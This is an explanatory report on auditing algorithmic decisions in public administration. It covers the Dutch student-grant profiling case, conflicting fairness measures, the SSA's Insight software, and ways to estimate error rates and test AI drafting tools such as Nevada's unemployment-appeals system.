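From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch Executive Agency for Education (DUO) used a simple formula to look for students who received a grant for living away from home but lived with their parents. It scored each student from 0 to 180, with higher scores for vocational students, younger students and those registered close to their parents. Staff then went through the list of scored students and chose whom to investigate, usually with a home visit.

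The criteria had been public since 2012. After the childcare benefits scandal, DUO checked in 2019 whether the profile discriminated directly, and found that it did not. According to Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing prejudice", 2024), DUO seems not to have considered indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. In 2023 journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whose lawyers were fighting DUO's accusations had a migration background.

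DUO hired Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation, to investigate. The national statistics office linked its records of where students and their parents were born to DUO's files and supplied only totals for groups of students, so the auditors could follow each group through the process without learning any individual's background. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compares students with a non-European migration background (born outside Europe, or with a parent who was) with students of Dutch origin.

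| Chance relative to students of Dutch origin | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk score | 2.0 times | 0.9 times |
| Selection for a check | 6.2 times | 3.6 times |

Students with a non-European background had higher scores in 2014 because of their education and their distance from their parents. They made up 63% of grant recipients in the lowest level of vocational education, compared with 13% at universities, and were more likely to live near their parents. They also tended to be older, which lowered their scores, but not enough to offset the other two effects.

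DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used a risk formula that put students whose parents' address was unknown in a separate category, which included many refugees and other immigrants. This lowered the share of students with a non-European background who received a high-risk score. An auditor who tested only the formula in 2019 could therefore have concluded that it no longer disadvantaged these students, even though DUO still checked them far more often.

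Much of the disparity therefore arose when staff chose from the list. Their instructions excluded student housing from home visits and pointed them towards students living near their parents, so DUO effectively counted distance twice. In 2014, students with the same postcode as their parents had risk scores 3.7 times the average, but received visits at 8.3 times the average rate. According to DutchNews.nl (2024), a separate investigation by the consultancy PwC found that staff made more checks in areas where many immigrants lived. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but it did not investigate how the disparity in their choices arose.

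### Searching for a disadvantaged group

An auditor without help from a statistics office can search for groups that a system treats differently. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tried this on the 2014 data. They used software that repeatedly split 214,599 students into clusters with similar education, age and distance from their parents, to find those with unusually many or few high-risk scores. They set aside a fifth of the data to check whether the differences were due to chance.

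In one cluster, 50% of students had a high-risk score, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two. The researchers used official statistics to estimate that 41% of that cluster had a non-European background, compared with 10% and 17% in the others.

The search worked, but an auditor could have learned almost all of what it found by reading the formula, which openly gave high scores to vocational students living near their parents. The search would be more useful for a learned model with hundreds of inputs. The clusters also don't show which ethnic or other protected group is at a disadvantage, so someone still has to find out who is in them.

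### Fairness measures that conflict

Auditors can compare groups by how often the agency selects people, how often it harms people who did nothing wrong, or how often its suspicions prove correct. These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. In another invented example, an agency suspends payments to everyone its software flags. In both groups, the software flags 80% of ineligible people and 10% of eligible people, but group A has four times as many ineligible people as group B.

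| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible people flagged | 1,600 of 2,000 | 400 of 500 |
| Eligible people flagged | 800 of 8,000 | 950 of 9,500 |
| Selection rate (share of everyone flagged) | 24% | 13.5% |
| Wrongly adverse rate (share of eligible people flagged) | 10% | 10% |
| Yield (share of flagged people who are ineligible) | 67% | 30% |

People in Group A can complain that the agency suspends them more often, and people in Group B can complain that most of those suspended in their group are innocent. The agency can reply that an eligible person has the same 10% risk of being suspended in either group.

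Equalising one measure across the groups makes another unequal. The agency could equalise selection rates by suspending only 1,350 of the 2,400 people flagged in group A, chosen at random. Group A's wrongly adverse rate would then fall to 5.6%, while group B's would stay at 10%. Equalising the yield by changing only group A's suspensions would be absurd, because the agency would have to suspend about 3,600 more people in that group whom the software had not flagged, nearly all of them eligible.

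A short formula shows why no adjustment can avoid the conflict. Let s be the selection rate, v the yield, w the wrongly adverse rate and p the share of the group that is ineligible. Then

s(1 − v) = w(1 − p)

because both sides equal the share of the group that the agency wrongly suspends. If s, v and w are the same in two groups, p must be the same too, unless the agency never suspends anyone wrongly.

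The Dutch figures show this conflict. In 2014 DUO checked about 3.2% of students with a non-European background and 0.5% of students of Dutch origin. Students with a non-European background were also three times as likely to receive a visit that found nothing wrong. But they were 6.2 times as likely to be selected, so each check on them was about half as likely to find nothing wrong (3.0 / 6.2). This is approximate because some visits never took place. DUO was too hard on these students when judged by selection rate or by visits that found nothing wrong, but too lenient when judged by yield, the share of checks that found a problem.

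The yield is the least reliable of the three. It depends on DUO's own findings of misuse, and students won one in four of their court cases, according to Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. A high average yield also doesn't show what DUO would have found by checking more students from the same group, since it may already have checked the most obvious cases.

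Holstege and colleagues used selection rates, partly because a rule's effect on each group matters under European discrimination law. They also had little choice, because DUO had established the correct outcome for only 3,179 of the 298,882 students in their data.

### Did the checks follow actual misuse?

If students with a non-European background misused the grant more often, even a good system would have selected more of them. DUO's random checks could in principle test this. In those checks, DUO found misuse by 3.6% of 387 students in 2014 and 3.8% of 293 in 2017, or about 25 students altogether.

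Algorithm Audit concluded that these samples were too small to compare the groups. If the 2014 sample had the same mix as all grant recipients, it included about 85 students with a non-European background. Three cases of misuse among them would give a 95% confidence interval for the misuse rate from under 1% to about 10%. Misuse alone could explain the sixfold gap in checks if the rate was about 10% for students with a non-European background and 1.7% for everyone else, and a sample this small could not rule that out. DUO would have needed about 750 random checks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a twofold difference in misuse rates (3% versus 6%).

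The samples were more useful for testing the criteria. The targeted process as a whole was effective, finding misuse in 38.9% of its checks in 2014, more than ten times the random rate. But the random checks gave no consistent support for using age or type of education, and supported only some of the distance categories. European law allows a neutral rule to disadvantage a group only if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A criterion that does not predict misuse fails that test even if misuse differs between groups. Small samples can miss a real link, but the government had to justify the criteria, and it told parliament that using type of education was not justified (Tweede Kamer (2024)).

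The education minister stopped the profiling in 2023 and apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. That October a court ruled that evidence from the discriminatory checks was invalid, and in November the minister announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students (Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*). The Dutch data protection authority also found that DUO had broken privacy law (DataGuidance's *Netherlands*).

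DUO switched to random checks. At the earlier rates, it would need about ten times as many visits to find the same amount of misuse. But once there are enough results, the statistics office could add them up by migration background and show whether misuse differs between the groups. An agency that goes back to targeting suspicious cases should keep some random checks for the same reason.

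## AI that checks rulings and AI that drafts them

Random checks are expensive because somebody has to read each file. Software can go through thousands of decisions at little cost. Since 2017, staff at the US Social Security Administration have used a program called Insight to look for mistakes in disability rulings. Language models can now read both the evidence and the ruling, and in Nevada one drafts rulings on unemployment appeals. Agencies that use such software still need people to decide a random sample of cases, but the software can make a small sample more informative.

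### How Insight checks a decision

Americans whose disability claims are denied can ask for a hearing before one of about 1,500 administrative law judges. A staff writer drafts the decision from the judge's instructions, and a claimant who loses can appeal to the Social Security Administration's appeals office. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes Insight, a program from that office that checks decisions for about 30 kinds of problems.

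Insight extracts the findings and reasoning from the text of a decision and retrieves data about the claimant from the agency's records. It then applies fixed rules and fairly simple learned models. For example, some disability rules depend on age, so Insight compares the rule cited in a decision with the claimant's date of birth.

Insight also checks for contradictions. Suppose a judge finds that a claimant can stand for only two hours a day, then refuses her claim because she could work as a shop assistant. A program can flag the conflict without determining which finding is wrong. Insight links each warning to the relevant policy, and the user makes any correction.

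Disability decisions suit this treatment because they follow a fixed order. The judge asks whether the claimant is working, whether she has a severe impairment, whether it matches one on an official list, whether she can do her old job, and whether she can do any other. Writers use templates that set out these steps, so the software can find each answer. Such software would be harder to build for a programme whose judges don't follow a set format.

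Insight checks the decision but doesn't check the medical evidence behind it. If a judge overlooks a hospital report and then reasons consistently from that mistake, Insight may not flag the decision. Some users wanted the program to search the claimant's file for a different date of onset, which it could not do. It also has no warnings for kinds of error its developers didn't anticipate. The VA's checklist for survivors' claims has the same weakness.

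### What checking every decision adds

A random sample leaves most errors uncorrected and can easily miss a rare type of error. Suppose an error affects 100 of 100,000 decisions. A random sample of 500 would probably include none of them. A program that checks all 100,000 and detects 80% of these errors would find 80, which staff could then correct.

False alarms can spoil this advantage. If the program also wrongly flags one sound decision in 200, it will produce about 500 false alarms, and only 80 of its 580 warnings (14%) will be real. Staff who find that six warnings in seven are baseless will probably start ignoring them, so warnings about a rare error need to be right nearly every time.

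Warnings across a whole caseload can also show where errors cluster. The appeals office found that nearly all of the judges' mistakes were inadvertent. They probably came from shortcuts that skipped part of the required analysis but usually still gave an acceptable result. Such a shortcut causes systematic error even when a person makes the decisions. If one judge's decisions keep triggering the same warning, the agency can look for the shortcut behind it.

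### Did Insight reduce errors?

*The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), an audit by the agency's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, reports the results of a study by the agency's appeals office. The study covered about 50,000 cases from the first five months in which all the office's analysts could use Insight. These analysts review judges' decisions and recommend whether to uphold them.

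| | With Insight | Without Insight |
|---|---|---|
| Errors recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cases that senior staff returned for more work | 12.6% | 21.5% |

Analysts who used Insight also finished cases 4.7 days sooner on average. These results are encouraging, but analysts chose whether to use the program and did so 55% to 60% of the time. More careful analysts may have been more likely to use it. Insight also did not handle dismissals or partly favourable decisions, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of case. The office could have measured Insight's effect more reliably by switching it on for a random half of cases.

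A second internal study looked at two of the warnings and found that they were correct more than 86% of the time. That figure doesn't measure what share of real problems trigger a warning, which an agency could estimate by deliberately inserting errors and counting how many are flagged.

The hearing offices, where the judges work, learned even less. They required staff who draft fully favourable decisions to use Insight, which was a reasonable place to start because claimants do not appeal a grant. Insight was meant to catch errors before the judge signed, so that the appeals office would send back fewer decisions, but the hearing offices did not track how many came back. They counted 6,636 uses between April and August 2018, and running it twice on the same draft counted as two uses.

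The agency told the auditors that Insight could not guarantee fewer returned cases, because many other factors affect the number. That is true, and it is why a comparison group is needed, since the same factors would affect that group too. Five hearing sites got Insight a year before the last of the others did, so the agency could have compared offices that had it with offices that were still waiting.

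The auditors also surveyed 274 staff who had used Insight, of whom 80% thought its warnings were accurate and 74% found them useful. One said Insight had flagged problems he had overlooked, while another had found legal errors that it missed. The agency's policy office had never checked that the warnings matched disability policy. The agency agreed to fix this and to measure whether Insight was meeting its goals, but three years later Glaze and colleagues still described formal evaluations of its effect as "limited". *INSIGHT*, the program's entry in the US government's data catalogue (updated in March 2025), states that the program "will" bring about better decisions.

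### Language models as reviewers

A language model can review a ruling that follows no template and compare it with the evidence. It needs access to that evidence, as the test with planted errors in financial briefs showed. Like Insight, a model that receives only the ruling would be unable to check it against the evidence.

The best evidence on legal files is the Los Angeles study of default judgments, in which law students did better with an AI assistant. But the study tested people working with a model rather than a model working alone, and it did not involve benefits claims. An agency that wants to use a model as a reviewer therefore has to test it on the agency's own cases. The results can also improve the estimate of the agency's error rate.

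### Combining an AI check with a human sample

Suppose an agency has made 100,000 decisions and a language model flags 6% of them as wrong. The agency can't report an error rate of 6%, because the model misses some errors and flags some correct decisions. So the agency draws 500 of the decisions at random, and people decide those cases again without seeing whether the model flagged them.

| Sampled decisions | People find an error | People find no error | Total |
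|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags an error | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Model flags nothing | 15 | 455 | 470 |
| Total | 40 | 460 | 500 |

The model missed an error in 15 cases (3%) and raised a false alarm in five (1%). On average, then, it reports two percentage points too few, and the agency adds that difference to the model's rate for the whole caseload:

6% + (15 − 5) / 500 = 8%

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. In this example the 500 cases alone would also have given 8% (40 of 500), but with a wider margin of error. The model has checked every decision, so its 6% has no sampling error. Only the correction does, and it varies little from case to case because people and the model agree on 96% of decisions. The correction is +1 in 3% of cases, −1 in 1% and zero in the rest, so its variance is 0.04 − 0.02². The 95% margins are

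combined: 1.96 × √((0.04 − 0.02²) / 500) = 1.7 points

people alone: 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 500) = 2.4 points

To get a margin of 1.7 points without the model, people would have to decide about 930 cases. The model has saved them 430.

The formula closely resembles the one used to adjust states' error rates in US food assistance, where state reviewers check many cases and federal reviewers check fewer, more carefully. That formula also includes a slope, which gives the state findings less weight when they predict the federal findings poorly. The simpler version used here has no slope, so if people and the model disagreed on more than about 7.4% of cases, the combined estimate would be less precise than one based on the human sample alone.

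The method works even if the model is inaccurate, as long as the sample that people check is random. If people checked only the 6,000 flagged decisions, they would find that about 5,000 of the flags were right but would miss the 3,000 errors that the model did not flag. *Governance by Evidence* (Veskoukis and Kalles, 2025) faced a version of this problem when it used a language model to find research papers that rely on legally protected kinds of data. Its human checks estimated mainly how often the model's positive labels were right, and it describes its totals as lower bounds.

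The human decisions also have to be correct. If reviewers recognise only 70% of the errors in the sample and raise no false alarms, the estimate will be around 5.6% instead of 8%, and its narrow margin of error will make it look trustworthy. Reviewers who see the model's answers first may also be swayed by them. If they always agreed with the model, the correction would be zero and the estimate would be the model's own 6%, much as happened with the states' figures in food assistance.

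### How long the estimate lasts

A correction measured in January may be wrong by June if the law, the claims or the model has changed. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, studied this problem for banks and other firms that let software approve or block payments. Deng proposes taking the highest error rate consistent with recent random audits and adding an allowance for how far the rate could have moved since. The firm should let the software act alone only if the total is within a limit set in advance. For example, if the audits put the error rate at no more than 3%, and it could rise by half a percentage point a month, audits averaging four months old would just meet a 5% limit.

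Deng proves that past audits cannot guarantee anything about current decisions without some assumption about change over time. In simulations on financial data, too few audits delayed automation, while too many used up the staff time that automation was supposed to save.

Wisconsin did not keep checking its AI system for unemployment claims after launch. The state worked with Google on the system during the pandemic and trained it on four million old claims. It could lift a hold on a payment or leave the decision to an employee, but it could not refuse benefits. The state cleared a backlog of about 770,000 claims, and a senior official said that the AI "made no mistakes". Ho and colleagues report that the state had relied on tests from before the launch, and that state auditors projected weekly error rates of between 5.5% and 26.8% over six months.

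It is unclear how much of this was the software's fault, and some of the variation may be chance. If the figures came from samples of 50 claims a week, a constant error rate of 15% would produce weekly results from about 5% to 25%. Only continued random checks could show whether the system was getting worse. The agency rejected the auditors' call for ongoing tests, apparently because it thought this meant retraining the model.

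### When one model checks another

People take weeks to decide even 500 cases, so an agency may want a second model to decide them instead. The main objection is that models share mistakes. Many learn from similar text, and two models that misread a rule in the same way will agree about every case the misreading affects.

Suppose one model drafts 10,000 yes-or-no rulings and another decides the same cases as a check. Each is right 90% of the time.

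| | Mistakes unrelated | Half of mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong drafts that the checker catches | 900 | 500 |
| Wrong drafts that the checker passes | 100 | 500 |
| Sound drafts that the checker disputes | 900 | 500 |
| Cases on which the models agree | 82% | 90% |

In the second column, the checker lets through five times as many errors, yet the two models agree more often. An agency that took agreement as a sign of quality would choose the worse checker. Accuracy scores would not help either, because both models are 90% accurate in each column. The agency has to know which cases each model gets wrong, so it needs human reference decisions for some cases.

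Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) offer a partial reply in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*. They used groups of equally accurate models and sent a case to a human expert when the group's answer was not clear-cut or when small changes to the input made the models' answers unstable. Far fewer wrong answers went unreviewed than with a single model, and the number of cases sent to the expert rose only moderately. Models trained for the same task evidently make some different mistakes, and comparing their answers helps find cases that deserve a second look.

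But Banerjee and colleagues also warn that several models can agree and "still be jointly wrong". Their tests classified short texts and rows of data, where a mistake may be specific to one item. Models are more likely to share a misunderstanding of a benefits rule. Agreement between models is therefore a reasonable way to choose which cases people read first, but it can't replace the random sample, which has to include cases on which every model agreed.

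A model may also miss more errors in text it wrote, or in text that resembles its own, than in other text. An agency can test for this by planting the same 100 errors in two sets of rulings, one written by the model and one by staff. If the model catches 80 of the errors in the staff's rulings and 60 in its own, a different model should do the checking. Some of the gap might arise because errors are harder to see in more fluent writing, so the agency should also have a second model check both sets. If the second model shows the same gap, the writing is the more likely cause.

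Neither problem undermines the combined estimate. If the model shares the original decision-maker's mistakes or favours its own work, it will miss more errors in the sample, and the correction will be larger. The margin of error will also be wider, accurately reflecting the greater uncertainty.

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

The tool in Nevada goes further than Insight because it drafts the ruling. When someone appeals a decision on unemployment benefits, an official called a referee holds a hearing by video. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) explains that software transcribes the hearing, and the AI compares the transcript with state and federal law and similar cases, then recommends a decision, which the referee has to verify. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the state used an existing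 Google model instead of training a new one. The model retrieves passages from a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals.

The state's employment department entered the tool for an award in 2025. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025) claims that the tool cut the time to reach a decision by up to 75% and that consistency had "significantly improved", but it gives no accuracy figure. In March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the department would start using the tool in the coming weeks, after disappointing accuracy had delayed it. Both claims therefore seem to predate the tool's official use, and the 75% may have come from trials on old appeals.

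In those trials, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law, and it did not gather information from all the documents in an appeal. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said that both faults had been fixed, but that teaching the AI to rule accurately "is taking a lot longer than we thought". The project's total cost is $2.6 million.

*Lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (Lyle, 2026) reports that the department was using the tool for appeals by September 2026. State senator Dina Neal said nobody had reviewed where it had failed or whether staff were deferring to it too readily. The department had planned to have a committee monitor the system weekly during development and quarterly after the launch, but without a random sample of independently decided appeals, the committee would have little evidence to judge the tool by.

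The contract requires a success rate of 90%, measured as the share of decisions that state workers judge correct. A small test would measure this imprecisely. If the tool is right in 45 of 50 test cases, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 78% to 97%. The score also depends on the mix of outcomes. If referees uphold the department's original decision in 75% of appeals, a program that upheld every decision would score 75% without analyzing any of the cases.

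Testing on old appeals also rewards a tool for repeating old mistakes if the old rulings count as the right answers. If referees decided 10% of those appeals wrongly, a perfect tool would score 90%, while one that reproduced every old ruling, including the mistakes, would score 100%. Nevada's tool could repeat old mistakes because it retrieves past appeals to help it decide.

### Five tests for a drafting system

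An auditor can learn a lot about a drafting system without knowing the right answer to any case. One method is to change a single fact that the law treats as irrelevant, such as the claimant's name, and see whether the outcome changes. Suppose an auditor prepares 200 pairs of appeals that differ only in whether the claimant's name sounds foreign. The outcome differs in 14 pairs, and in 12 of those the claimant with the foreign-sounding name loses. If names had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

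A system can pass this test by ignoring the facts, so the auditor also needs pairs that differ in one decisive fact. Unemployment insurance is for people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. If the employer's letter says in one file that the workshop closed and in the other that the claimant stole from it, the outcome should usually differ. The decisive fact should sometimes appear on page 40 of the file and sometimes only in the transcript, because Nevada's tool had trouble gathering information from every document.

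Both tests need a baseline because the outcome may vary even when nothing in the file changes, so the auditor should submit identical files more than once. If the outcome changes in 7% of identical pairs, the 14 changes out of 200 in the name test are no more than noise, and only their direction is suspicious. A few repeats are not enough to show that a result is stable. If the system refuses a particular claim 20% of the time, five attempts will all produce a grant about a third of the time. It takes 14 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a refusal. A system that treats identical claimants differently is unfair even if its average accuracy is good.

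Someone also has to check every fact and legal authority that a draft cites. If a ruling relies on 20 facts and each is correct 99% of the time, independently of the others, 18% of rulings will contain at least one mistake. Software can confirm that a cited section exists and was in force on the relevant date, but a person should judge whether it supports the conclusion. Checking citations would reveal one of Nevada's two faults, the wrong law, but not the overlooked documents, because a draft does not cite a document that the system never took into account. To find those, the auditor has to go through the list of documents in the appeal and check whether the draft deals with each one that matters.

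The last test compares the system with several adjudicators who decide the same appeals separately. It is the only one of the five tests that measures accuracy, and it also shows how much accuracy is possible. If three adjudicators all agree on 80 of 100 appeals, the auditor can count the system's mistakes on those 80 with some confidence. On the other 20, checking whether the system matches the majority about as often as an individual adjudicator does is more useful. The results should list wrongful refusals separately from wrongful grants.

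### What a referee's signature adds

Nevada's officials stress that a person approves every ruling. This is a stronger safeguard than it would be in many systems, because the referee seems to be the same person who held the hearing and would probably notice if a draft misreported what a witness had said. A reviewer who sees only the file would be less likely to notice.

The Nevada Independent reports that the tool takes five minutes, that human review can add 10 to 30 minutes, and that a decision without AI takes from 10 minutes to several hours. The new process is therefore slower in the simplest appeals, and most of the time saved has to come from long cases, where 30 minutes of review replaces several hours of work. These cases also have the most documents to check, so the referee is likely to review them least thoroughly, even though their mistakes are the hardest to find. In Los Angeles,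 the court attorneys missed serious defects when they checked long files quickly.

Suppose the tool drafts 1,000 rulings, 100 of them wrong, and referees working without it would get 50 wrong. To do as well with the tool, they have to correct 50 of the wrong drafts without introducing new errors. If they correct only 40 and introduce none, the department will issue 60 wrong rulings, 10 more than it would without the tool. The contract's 90% standard applies to the tool's decisions, but claimants are affected by the final rulings, which also depend on the referees.

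Staff can also trust software too little. Ho and colleagues describe a program in Connecticut that prepared food assistance renewals for caseworkers. Many caseworkers distrusted it and repeated its work, and cases took longer on average than before. Some thought the program's notes came from a colleague who was avoiding work.

Social Security handled a similar risk more cautiously than Nevada. Its appeals office built a model that estimated a claimant's chance of winning, and used it to move likely winners to the front of the queue. The office withheld the estimates from the people deciding the cases to avoid influencing them. This was wise because the model's forecasts were poor, predicting awards in 10% of cases when the usual rate was about 3%.

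Nevada could borrow the idea by having referees record the outcome they favour before they open the draft. This would take a minute or two after each hearing. When the two outcomes differ, a second referee could decide the appeal without knowing which outcome came from the AI. For a random share of appeals, the referee should write the ruling without an AI draft, so that the department can compare accuracy and time with and without the tool. The department could also plant a few wrong drafts in closed appeals and count how many the referees catch.

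The department says referees' decisions and feedback will be used to refine the AI. If referees approve wrong drafts, this could train the system to repeat the mistakes. It would be safer to refine the AI with corrections from the random sample.

Nevada's legislature will consider a bill on government use of AI in the session that begins on February 1, 2027. Neal expects agencies to reply that everything is fine, and says she will then ask for an audit. The auditors will need each original draft, the ruling the referee signed, and a record of how long the referee had the draft open. Without the drafts, they could not tell whether a referee had corrected the tool's errors or there had been none to correct.
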